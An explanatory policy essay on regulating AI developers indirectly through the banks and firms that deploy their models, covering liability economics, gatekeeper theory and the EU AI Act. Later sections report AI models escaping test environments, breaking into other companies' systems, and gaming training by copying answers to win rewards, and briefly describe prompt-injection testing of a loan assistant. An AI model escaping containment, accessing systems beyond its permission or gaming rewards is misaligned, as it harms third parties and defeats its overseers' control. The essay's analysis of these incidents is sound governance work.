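# Enforcing AI safety standards through the firms that buy and use AI

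## Why regulate AI through the firms that use it

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence by setting rules for developers, the organisations that train AI models, or for deployers, the firms and public bodies that use AI systems in their own work. Most countries have no leading developer on their territory, but they can inspect and fine the banks, hospitals and ministries there that use foreign models. Governments that regulate through deployers try to use this power to influence developers abroad. The law places a duty on buyers, who then ask sellers for what they need to meet it. Governments have used the same method for minerals from war zones, labour conditions in foreign factories and personal data.

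Firms that buy or use AI would ask for a safety standard, meaning a checkable requirement on a model or its developer, such as a test, a limit on risk or a duty to report incidents. An alignment standard is a safety standard that covers whether a model pursues the aims and respects the limits people gave it.

### From the developer to the loan applicant

Suppose a bank in Chile uses a loan assistant, software that reads an applicant's accounts, drafts a credit report and recommends a decision. Such products are on sale. *Generative AI-Powered Efficiency*, a page from the banking software company nCino, advertises a generative AI adviser for bankers and promises better loan approval times. In the Chilean case, an American developer trained the model that the assistant uses. A cloud host runs the model in its data centres and rents out access. A software vendor builds the assistant on top of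 the model and sells it to the bank, which uses it when deciding whether to give the applicant a loan.

The developer knows the most about the model. It holds the training data, the test results and the list of known failures, and it can retrain the model or change its safeguards for every customer at once. But it knows very little about the loan. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers do not know how customers will use their models. Whether the developer sees any of the bank's traffic depends on the cloud host. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out many developers' models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says that it does not, and that each model sits in an account its developer cannot enter. But *Data retention*, part of AWS's technical documentation,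 describes a setting under which Bedrock keeps customers' data and shares it with the developer, and customers must accept that setting to use certain models.

The vendor writes the standing instructions that shape every answer, connects the model to the bank's records and may fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples). But even the vendor has only a partial view, because each organisation in the chain can add its own instructions and sees only those, according to *Position is Power* (2025), a study of how such instructions introduce bias.

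A bank chooses the vendor of its lending model, sets the score below which staff reject an applicant, and decides whether a loan officer reviews the result, but it cannot inspect the model. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) traced this division of control in hiring software, and they expect the same conditions in finance. They describe employers who choose and configure the tools and bear the legal liability, but often receive a high-level summary instead of proper documentation. Applicants can complain or contest a decision, but they cannot see the scoring method.

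Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that cooperation between the parties would not fully solve this problem, because bias can arise from the way a system's parts combine, and no single party sees enough to audit the whole system. A document-reading tool may treat everyone the same when tested alone but still contribute to discrimination when combined with a particular ranking method and cut-off. Researchers call the limit of each party's view its "accountability horizon".

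### A few developer states, many deployer states

Leading AI developers are concentrated in very few places. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China. The full chapter, which uses an earlier snapshot of the same data, lists five from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The underlying list is hand-picked, so the counts show a general pattern but are not complete. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) found that the top 200 models came from only seven countries, and that the United States and China had 86% of the world's data-centre capacity.

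AI use is far more widespread than AI development. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured use in 147 economies in *AI Diffusion Technical Report*. Singapore had no model in Microsoft's top 200, but Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 63.4% of people there aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in March 2026. These surveys count individuals, not firms, so they give only a rough idea of where the deployers are.

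Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer (2024), in *Global AI Governance—Part 1*, apply the distinction between developers and deployers to countries, and call most of the world "deployer states". Such a state may pass a law that covers foreign developers, and international law may well permit it, but the law is hard to enforce because a small state usually cannot reach the people responsible or the company's assets. The state can more easily enforce rules against a local bank that uses the AI, because the bank has an office, a board and money in the country.

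In *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue for regulating firms that deploy AI, such as banks. Training a leading model takes extraordinary resources, but fine-tuning and deploying one resembles ordinary software work, so they expect many small and medium-sized firms to do it. If they are right, regulating deployers has several advantages. The state can punish a deployer without help from any other government. No small group of very large firms shares an interest in lax enforcement, and firms that obey the rules have a reason to act against rivals that don't. The regulator does not have to compete with a few very rich companies to hire people who understand the technology. Deployers may also welcome rules on developers, since they would get safer products and share the liability.

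All this depends on deployer markets staying competitive, so Hacker and colleagues tell states to prevent concentration first. That condition is hard to meet. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted business ties between AI organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. Among the 1,204 companies with ties concerning models, the best-connected tenth held about 85% of the ties, and concentration across the whole network has risen even as more companies have joined it. The search started from 36 large developers, which tilts the data towards those firms, and a count of ties does not measure market share. Still, a country may have hundreds of deployers that all buy from the same three vendors. Concentration matters less for the bank. Banking is also concentrated in many countries, but banks need a licence, and a supervisor can threaten to withdraw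 it even when the market is concentrated.

Limited capacity is a simpler obstacle. When Hacker and colleagues compared budgets, the EU had set aside 46.5 million euros for its AI Office, while Britain alone had set aside the equivalent of 116 million euros for its AI Safety Institute. Most deployer states will have much less.

The three authors also make the large concession that deployers cannot deal with every risk from general-purpose AI. In July 2026, for example, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to press reports that Cen and colleagues collected. No bank had bought those models, so a rule on how banks use AI would not have applied, although a duty to investigate suppliers could at least have prompted questions about how OpenAI runs its tests.

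For risks of this kind, Hacker and colleagues propose that deployer states form coalitions to write international technical standards. Standards bodies usually give each national member one vote, so a small country has more influence there than it would by legislating alone. They also mention pooling purchasing power, but aren't very confident it would work. In the last post of the series, *Global AI Governance* (2024), they conclude that probably only a few powerful countries will continue to be able to regulate the big developers effectively.

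Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, are more sceptical of this approach. They examined British and EU rules on online platforms, data protection and finance, along with the EU's AI Act, and concluded that regulating only the firms that use AI is unlikely to work, because such a firm is responsible for risks it can neither understand nor control. It could in theory use contracts to get the missing information from suppliers, but commercial secrecy gets in the way, and the firm may not know what to ask for. They propose bringing suppliers into the regulatory system, either directly or through official guidance on what users should obtain from them. They expect Britain to designate major AI providers as "critical third parties" of the financial sector by the end of 2026, which would put those providers partly under financial regulation.

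The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Reed and colleagues want the deployer to remain primarily responsible, and guidance on what to obtain from suppliers also works through the buyer. Nobody in this debate thinks the Chilean bank can make a model safe. The open question is whether the bank can get an answer from its supplier when it has a legal reason to ask.

### Four legal tools

A state that wants the bank to ask has four tools available, and the laws in force often combine them.

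| Tool | Who checks | Who pays | How a foreign developer feels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conduct duty on the deployer**: oversee the system, keep logs, stop using it when it looks dangerous | A regulator, such as the bank supervisor | The deployer, in compliance costs and fines | Requests for instructions, logs and controls; lost sales if nobody can use the product lawfully |
| **Liability for harm**: compensate the people the system injures | A court, once somebody sues | The deployer or its insurer, unless it can recover the money from a supplier | Claims for reimbursement; demands for warranties |
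| **Due diligence duty about suppliers**: investigate them, act on the risks found, keep or publish a record | The deployer checks the supplier; a regulator or the public checks the record | The deployer, for the investigation and for any failure to do it | Questionnaires, audits and the threat of losing the contract |
| **Market access by home country**: buy only from developers in approved countries | A government body that assesses foreign law | Deployers that lose a supplier; developers shut out of the market | Exclusion until its own government changes the law |

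A conduct duty puts little pressure on the developer. The Chilean bank can satisfy much of it by training a loan officer to review the assistant's recommendations, without any change to the model. Reed and colleagues describe how such a duty also gives firms a reason not to monitor closely, because monitoring produces evidence against them and a firm that doesn't look can plead ignorance. A conduct duty therefore needs to be paired with compulsory logging.

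Liability is a blunter tool, because it applies only after the harm and only if a victim can prove a case. It also tends to fall on the deployer and not the developer. Courts in most settings limit liability to harm that the defendant could have foreseen, and Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, observe that the developer of a general-purpose model can foresee few of its eventual uses. Telephone makers, similarly, are not liable for crimes that people plan by telephone. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that developers should escape responsibility, since developers keep control of the core system and are few enough to have great market power. But to divide the blame for a refused loan, a court has to work out what the vendor's fine-tuning changed, which is slow and expensive.

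Due diligence makes the buyer ask about the developer's own practices more directly than other tools do, including practices that never affect the buyer's product. Its weakness is that the buyer may collect the paperwork without changing anything.

Granting AI developers market access based on their home country puts pressure on governments rather than on companies. It shuts out even careful developers from unapproved countries, and it admits careless ones from approved countries unless those countries' laws are strict enough to catch them.

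### What a buyer could ask for

A procurement officer cannot check whether a model "is aligned", so an alignment standard is useful in a contract only if it specifies things that a buyer can request and a third party can verify.

The most obvious option is a named test. Wang and colleagues list three properties that regulators have come to expect of AI evaluations: a clear target, coverage of the intended uses, and results that another evaluator can reproduce. Evaluations of models built for one task can have all three. Each is harder to achieve for general-purpose models, because they have no single task or fixed set of uses, and small changes in instructions or fine-tuning alter their behaviour. A narrow test can avoid these problems. For the loan assistant, a contract might require the vendor to submit documents containing hidden instructions to approve the loan, and to report how often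 the assistant follows them. The contract would specify the versions of the test and the model, and the highest acceptable failure rate. The developer would run a comparable test on the model before the vendor adapts it, since a good result for one version does not guarantee a good result for the other.

A buyer such as a bank could also insist that the developer publish a safety framework, a document that states in advance which test results would lead the developer to add safeguards or hold back a release. The bank could check whether the framework exists and whether the developer reported results against it, though it could not judge whether the thresholds are wise.

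Documentation would cover the model's known failures, how it was tested and the uses its developer advises against. But as Reed and colleagues note, a developer probably cannot predict how the risks of using the model at a bank in Frankfurt differ from those in London. Incident notices fill part of this gap. A useful clause would require the developer to tell customers about serious failures, including those in its own laboratory, within a fixed number of days, and to name the affected versions so that the bank can switch them off.

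A regulator can easily check these items, because confirming that someone ran a test or filed a report doesn't require judging its quality. Whether the items improve safety therefore depends on how well the rule-makers chose them, as Reed and colleagues say of the EU's AI Act. Buyers also start with limited information about the models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, by Stanford HAI's count, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data for several of their largest systems.

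### The Brussels effect

AI developers might meet a demand from one country's banks with a special version only for that country. The hope for wider change rests on the Brussels effect, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's 2012 name for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU without a treaty. In its de facto form, companies that must meet an EU rule to sell there adopt it worldwide, because making one product costs less than making two. In its de jure form, other governments copy the rule into their own law, sometimes at the urging of companies that already comply and want their competitors to bear the same cost.

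Hacker and colleagues see this kind of leverage in the AI Act, since American and Chinese firms that want European customers have to meet European standards. But Wang and colleagues cite research predicting that firms will exploit the Act's geographical limits to keep serving EU customers while avoiding its requirements. A Chilean rule would also have much less leverage than one from the EU, which is an unusually large market. The de facto form works only if developers would rather change their products than leave the market, and the de jure form works only if neighbouring countries are willing to copy the rule.

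## When a penalty on the buyer changes what the seller builds

A developer has a commercial reason to fix its model if customers would otherwise pay less for it or stop buying it. The strength of that reason depends on pass-through, the share of a buyer's new cost or duty that reaches the seller through prices, contracts or lost sales. Suppose a new law costs the Chilean bank 100,000 euros a year for as long as it uses its loan assistant. If the vendor cuts its annual price by 40,000 euros in response, pass-through is 40%.

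The side that can walk away more easily usually bears less of the cost. A bank can credibly threaten to leave if it can return to human credit officers or buy from a rival vendor, but not if it has rebuilt its systems around one product. In the simplest textbook monopoly, where sales fall in a straight line as the price rises and every customer costs the same to serve, half of the buyer's cost reaches the seller. The amount can shrink again at each step up the supply chain. If half of the bank's cost reaches the vendor and the vendor passes half of that on to the developer, the developer bears a quarter.

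A discount doesn't help the people the loan assistant harms. The developer will change the model only if doing so costs less than the discounts and lost sales.

### A flaw that 200 firms share

Suppose 200 firms use the same model, and a flaw in it causes outsiders an expected 100,000 euros of harm per firm each year, or 20 million in total. The developer can remove the flaw for 5 million a year. Each firm can halve the harm from its use of the model by spending 30,000 a year, for example on staff who check the output. If neither the developer nor the firms are liable, they have no financial reason to take these measures, and the outsiders bear the loss.

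Now suppose a law makes each firm pay for all the harm it causes. A firm that takes its own precautions spends 30,000 and still owes 50,000 in damages, for a total of 80,000. Doing nothing would leave it owing 100,000, so it would pay up to 80,000 for a model without the flaw. Together, the 200 firms would pay up to 16 million. The developer fixes the model, and the price falls between 25,000 and 80,000 per firm, depending on who bargains better.

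| Who is liable, and how often they pay | Most that each liable firm would pay for a fix | Total | Does it cover the 5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 firms, for all harm | 80,000 | 16 million | Yes |
| 10 firms, for all harm | 80,000 | 0.8 million | No |
| 63 firms, for all harm | 80,000 | 5.04 million | Barely |
| 200 firms, for 1 harm in 20 | 5,000 | 1 million | No |
| 200 firms, for 1 harm in 4 | 25,000 | 5 million | Exactly |

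A small country whose law covers only 10 of the 200 firms can't change what the developer builds, however strict the law is. It needs enough neighbours with similar laws that together they cover 63 firms. Weak enforcement has the same effect as narrow coverage, and it also makes firms less likely to take precautions themselves. When victims win compensation for only 1 harm in 20, a firm that spends 30,000 on checking saves 2,500 in damages. The checking pays for itself only if victims win compensation for more than 60% of harms.

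The example assumes that buyers know about the flaw, can pay the damages and have no substitute for the model. It also assumes that the developer gains nothing else from the fix, and that the buyers can act together. The last assumption is strong because, if the fix would reach every customer, each firm would rather let the others pay for it. The developer can avoid this problem by selling the fixed model as a separate, more expensive version, but firms in countries without the law would then probably keep the flawed one.

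Rival sellers also make coordination less necessary, because a firm can switch to a competitor that has fixed the problem. Competition would push the extra price towards 25,000 per firm, which is the developer's cost per firm when all 200 buy. A single seller could charge nearly 80,000 and keep most of the gain, though the outsiders would be just as safe. In this example, market power affects who pays for the fix more than whether it happens. A very large developer might still decide that a possible 11 million profit isn't worth its engineers' time.

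### Firms too poor to pay

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, analyzed the general case of products, such as guns and lawnmowers, that can injure people other than the user. In their model, the maker can spend money on safety features and the user can take care, and both make such injuries less likely. If users can pay for all the harm they cause, the best rule makes users alone liable. Users then take the right amount of care and pay makers for the right safety features. They also buy the right quantity, because the price plus the damages they expect to owe reflects the full cost to society.

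This is encouraging for a state that can reach only the user. But Hay and Spier assume that makers compete perfectly and that buyers can see exactly how safe a product is, and neither assumption fits AI well.

Their result also fails when users cannot pay for the harm they cause. If each firm in the example instead has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident costing 10 million euros, the expected harm per firm is still 100,000 euros. But a firm with assets of 1 million can lose only that million, so it would pay at most 10,000 for a fixed model. All 200 firms together would offer 2 million, which is less than the developer's cost of fixing the flaw, so the flaw would remain. Each firm would need assets of at least 2.5 million for their combined offers to cover that cost. A rule on deployers is therefore likely to work better for banks than for start-ups.

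Hay and Spier propose that the maker cover the shortfall when users cannot pay in full for harm. The user and maker together then bear the whole harm, so the maker has a reason to invest in safety. Compulsory insurance would correct how much users buy, but would not by itself lead makers to add safety features.

Charging makers for the shortfall raises the price for everyone, and if careful users are more sensitive to price than dangerous ones, the careful users stop buying first. Makers that cannot tell rich customers from poor ones may also sell the rich ones more safety than is worth the money. A more basic difficulty for a deployer state is that it has to be able to collect from the maker.

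### When to make one firm police another

Legal scholars have studied the same problem in other trades. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) used the term "gatekeeper liability" for penalties on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006) quotes the four conditions under which Kraakman thought such liability made sense, which are useful for checking the plan to regulate developers through banks.

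The misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties on the developer must fail to deter it. Penalties often fail in states that use foreign AI, because those states cannot easily punish the developer. The buyers, as gatekeepers, must also lack enough reason of their own to intervene, which depends on the kind of failure. A bank already worries about a model that approves borrowers who default, but it loses much less when the model turns down someone who would have repaid.

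Kraakman also required that gatekeepers be able and willing to prevent misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other partners it could find. This condition is the hardest to meet. A bank that rejects a model prevents only its own use of it, and the developer keeps selling to everyone else, as in the case of the 10 firms. Finally, the law must be able to get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at reasonable cost, and a bank that cannot inspect a model will struggle to detect it.

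Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties. A bank that fears a penalty might drop a useful product or stop buying from small vendors that cannot afford an audit.

Detection is easier if the gatekeeper has a simple job. Kraakman distinguished "bouncers", who turn away parties that fail a simple criterion, from "chaperones", who monitor and influence a client over a long relationship. A bank could act as a bouncer if it only had to check for a certificate or a pass on a named test. Few banks could chaperone a developer, but a large software vendor might be able to.

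*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that such schemes are worth having only if, combined with direct liability, they deter wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives. That standard may be hard to meet in a state that can fine developers directly. For a state that cannot, the realistic alternative may be to do nothing. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo describes regulators who already require firms to reserve the right to inspect their business partners, and to pressure or punish those that break the rules. He sees this as a promising tool for regulators with little money, but warns that bad design would give firms wide and unaccountable authority over others.

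### How a weak standard can lower safety

So far the developer has either fixed the flaw or carried on as before. But a rule on buyers can also lead the developer to do less than it did without the rule. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, showed how with a model of two firms: a developer, and a downstream firm that adapts the developer's technology for a particular use, like the vendor of the loan assistant. The game has four steps:

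1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the downstream firm or both.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds the technology to a safety level, *s*₀.
4. The downstream firm raises it to a final level, *s*₁.

Either firm can quit, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version safety is the only thing they invest in, and revenue equals the final level of safety. Costs rise with the square of each firm's contribution, so every further improvement is more expensive than the last. If the firms split the revenue equally, their profits are:

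- developer: ½*s*₁ − *s*₀²
- downstream firm: ½*s*₁ − (*s*₁ − *s*₀)²

Without regulation, each firm contributes 0.25 to safety, because contributing more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final safety level is 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.49 from the downstream firm alone, slightly below the product's current level of 0.50. The developer can now spend nothing on safety, because the downstream firm has to reach 0.49 or leave the market. Reaching 0.49 alone costs the downstream firm 0.240, and its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it stays in for a profit of about 0.005. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49.

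That loss is small, but with an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 also reduces safety, and the lowest of these reduce it by almost a quarter. In Laufer and colleagues' own worked case, the minimum is also 0.49, but the firms choose the split that maximizes their total profit. Safety again drops to 0.49, the developer takes 88% of the revenue, and the downstream firm only breaks even.

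They also prove that, with costs of this form, some weak minimum standard imposed only on the downstream firm will lower safety however the firms split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. Safety falls further when the developer's share is larger, which is a reason to worry about markets with few developers.

A minimum above 0.50 cannot backfire in this way while both firms stay in the market, but it can still divide earnings unevenly. With an equal split, a minimum of 1.0 on the downstream firm alone doubles safety, but that firm earns nothing while the developer earns 0.41. If the regulator also requires 0.5 from the developer, safety is still 1.0 and each firm earns 0.25, more than either earned without regulation.

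The firms could not reach that outcome through promises alone. If the developer trusted the downstream firm's promise and invested 0.5, the downstream firm would add only 0.25, because that would raise its profit to 0.3125. The developer would be left with 0.125, less than it started with. A binding rule on both firms prevents the downstream firm from gaining by investing less than it promised.

Laufer and colleagues found the same pattern when they used a computer to solve 49,686 versions of the game in which firms could invest in performance as well as safety. Weak minimum safety standards aimed mainly at the downstream firm lowered safety, and the two firms did best together when the regulator set requirements for both. In one set of simulations where only the downstream firm faced a rule, the developer invested only in performance.

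Liability on buyers alone worked in the example of the 200 firms, which seems to contradict these results, but that example differs from the game in two ways. Its developer was already doing nothing about the flaw, so it had no effort to withdraw. Its buyers could also pay specifically for the fix, whereas the firms in the game settle their split before either invests, and no contract ties the developer's income to its safety work. In addition, a liable firm keeps paying for any harm that remains, while a minimum standard adds no reason to exceed the minimum. The risk of backfiring is therefore greatest when the regulator sets a low, fixed standard and buyers cannot write the developer's obligations into the contract.

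The game is a simplification that treats safety as a single number the regulator can measure and leaves out competition between developers. In Fast Company's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer says the model does not measure any existing law or show which legal instrument policymakers should use. It does give them a reason to ask how a developer will respond before they regulate its customers.

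### Making developer and deployer liable together

*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer from the research organisation LawAI, advises policymakers to identify the actor best placed to prevent each harm. Laufer thinks looking for a single best actor is misguided, because a rule on one firm changes what the others do. An alternative is to make both the buyer and the seller liable.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) argues for joint liability in some cases, depending on whether the firms keep updating the system after release and whether the problem comes from outside events or from people who manipulate the system. A car park's number-plate reader rarely needs an update. If it fails because the country changes its number plates, the developer should be liable, and if it fails because a driver uses a fake plate, the operator should be. Liability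 is harder to divide for a chatbot that keeps learning from user data. If somebody feeds it corrupted data, Kretschmer and colleagues would hold both the developer and the deployer liable.

Kretschmer and colleagues support shared liability mainly for practical reasons. The last firm in the chain often lacks the knowledge or technical means to correct a fault, and the developer cannot retrain a model after every complaint. A good correction may need both firms, and shared liability gives them a reason to cooperate. Kretschmer and colleagues would also forbid developers to shift the duty onto customers by contract, and would let developers escape liability only if they disclosed enough about their data and other inputs.

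In the example of the 200 firms, a developer that had to pay half of the damages would owe 10 million a year. It would choose to fix the flaw for 5 million, without the buyers having to organise.

But Kretschmer and colleagues also warn that heavy liability on developers favours large companies, which can bear the legal risk more easily, and may steer research away from unfamiliar uses. Dividing liability is difficult too. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, proposes that courts trace each actor's deliberate choices, from the developer's training goal to the deployer's instructions. Courts would then assign shares of liability according to how specific those choices were and how foreseeable the harm was. He still lists the size of each share as an open problem when many parties build one system.

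If a state cannot reach the developer, joint liability may in practice fall on the buyer alone. A Chilean applicant might win against both companies but collect only from the bank. The bank would then have to recover the developer's share abroad, possibly under a contract that caps what the developer owes.

### What buyers cannot see

Liability gives a bank a reason to want a safer model, but does not help the bank recognise one. Alignment is especially hard for a customer to judge. Suppose a developer's own tests show that a new model sometimes deceives people and does things it was not authorised to do, and the developer sells it anyway. A bank that tried the model on a few hundred loan files might notice nothing wrong.

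Customers lack some of the relevant evidence because they see only the finished model and have no record of which behaviour earned rewards in training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes what OpenAI found when it investigated the July escape. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and OpenAI's system sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent exploited a vulnerability to reach the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and was rewarded for succeeding.

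Buyers will pay much less for a fix they doubt. Suppose each of the 200 firms thinks there is a 50% chance that the developer's announced fix is real. A firm that buys it still expects to owe 50,000 in damages, so it would pay at most 30,000 instead of 80,000. The total offer falls from 16 million to 6 million, and if confidence drops below 45%, the offer no longer covers the developer's cost. The developer also has an incentive to announce a fix without making it. Independent testing would help with both problems, provided the tester has access to the model and, for some questions, to the training records.

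### Harm before any sale

A developer can also cause harm while it is still training or testing a model, when there is no deployer to hold liable. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's models were looking for the answers to a security test, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported on July 30 that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

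No customer's use of a model caused the damage. In terms of the earlier example, no firms are liable, so no one would offer to pay for a fix.

Even the European Commission, which can act against developers directly, has uncertain authority over incidents that occur before a model's release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. But the AI Act exempts testing before market release, as Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that the relevant duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, and that OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The Commission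 could still open formal investigations as early as December 2026, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

Some European lawmakers want new legislation. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that several members of the European Parliament see a gap in the law because people and businesses are not fully protected when large developers run harmful experiments.

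A deployer state could still use a due diligence duty to forbid its banks to buy from any developer that fails to isolate its tests properly or to report escapes. But the pressure on the developer would depend on the sales it stood to lose in that country, and would not increase with the damage an escaped model could cause.

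## The EU's AI Act and product liability rules

The European Union's market is large enough for it to regulate foreign AI developers directly, and its AI Act does so. The Act also imposes duties on deployers, and a separate directive can make European importers pay for harm caused by defective foreign products. Most of these rules govern how a firm uses an AI system, and only a few give it a reason to reject an unsafe one.

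The Act's main rules for deployers cover "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others serve purposes listed in Annex III, including hiring, policing and judging whether people are likely to repay a loan. In EU law, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. Suppose a bank in Lisbon buys the same loan assistant as the Chilean bank. The vendor is the provider of a high-risk system, the American developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, and the bank is a deployer.

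### What a deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out most of the duties. The Lisbon bank must use the assistant according to the vendor's instructions. It must assign oversight of the assistant to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which presumably rules out a junior clerk who can't overrule a recommendation. As far as the bank controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and representative enough for the assistant's purpose. If the vendor designed the assistant for salaried people, for example, the bank should be wary of giving it the accounts of market traders.

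The bank must also monitor the assistant. If it has reason to think the assistant may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the vendor and the regulator without undue delay. It must report serious incidents immediately, to the vendor first. Financial firms satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, so a bank that already has a committee to check its credit models may not need to do much more.

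The bank must keep the assistant's automatic logs for at least six months, but only those under its control, so records on the vendor's servers may fall outside the duty. It must also tell loan applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them, and employers must tell workers before using one in the workplace. Public bodies may not use a high-risk system that they find is missing from the EU's database. Police generally need approval from a judge or similar authority within 48 hours if they search recorded footage for a particular suspect's face.

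Before first using the assistant, the bank must assess how it could affect fundamental rights. This duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment describes how, how often and for how long the bank will use the assistant, who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, who will oversee the assistant, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. The bank sends the results to the regulator. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the vendor. But Article 27 does not oblige the bank to drop the assistant if it finds serious risks.

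### When a deployer becomes a provider

Providers of high-risk systems have much heavier duties than deployers, including testing, technical documentation and a formal assessment that the system complies with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 25* page explains that a deployer takes on these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. Changing the purpose is the easiest of these to do by accident. If the Lisbon bank subscribes to a general office chatbot and a branch manager starts asking it which applicants are likely to repay, the bank may have to give the regulator all the evidence that a specialist vendor would have prepared.

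*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, spelled out that the chatbot's supplier must then give the bank technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted access for testing. A careful buyer would ask for much the same. But the supplier has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough, and the bank would then have to find another supplier or prove the system's safety without the supplier's help.

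A related rule requires the vendor of the loan assistant and the developer that supplies its model to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the vendor needs to comply with the Act. The omnibus added AI models to the list of supplies that need such an agreement. The rule exempts free and open-source components, but not general-purpose models. This is awkward for a vendor that uses an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter). The vendor may never have spoken to the developer and may have nobody to sign the agreement with.

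A vendor that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of that model only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of fine-tuning with about a third of the computing power used for the original training. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) divides the supply chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. Real supply chains are often more complex than the Act's categories, as CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out, and they change faster. For example, a bank might deploy one system, fine-tune another and sell a third to smaller banks.

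### Firms outside the EU

The Act covers any provider that supplies the EU market, wherever it is based. It also covers providers and deployers abroad if people use a system's output in the EU, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For example, the Lisbon bank might hire a company in Bangalore to run the loan assistant there and email applicants' scores to Lisbon. The Act would apply to the company and its vendor even though the software never enters the EU. Without this rule, banks could avoid the Act by moving the work offshore. A Portuguese regulator would still struggle to collect a fine in Bangalore, and would probably start by questioning the bank.

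Developers of general-purpose models must separately give vendors that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Regulators can ask for more, including the results of the developer's own tests, which the Act does not guarantee to vendors. Developers can also protect trade secrets. The information goes to the vendor, so the bank learns only what the vendor passes on.

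Developers of open-source models with public parameters don't have to provide this documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A vendor that builds on a smaller open-source model may therefore have to test it without the developer's help.

### Fines

A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller firms. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, the same ceiling applies to importers and, since the omnibus, to suppliers that withhold the cooperation or written agreements that Article 25 requires. This gives a vendor some help when it asks a much larger developer for information, because the developer can now be fined for refusing.

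The original list of finable breaches in Article 99 does not include skipping the fundamental rights assessment, and the omnibus did not add it. Member states must still set penalties for any breach of the Act, so the penalty for skipping the assessment will depend on national law.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to the same general ceiling as deployers, but only if it finds that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. A developer with sales of 20 billion euros could face a fine of up to 600 million euros.

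### A delayed timetable

The Lisbon bank does not yet have to follow any of the rules for high-risk systems. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, but the omnibus postponed them by 16 months. It postponed the rules for AI in regulated products by a year. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates:

| Date | What starts |
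|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties |
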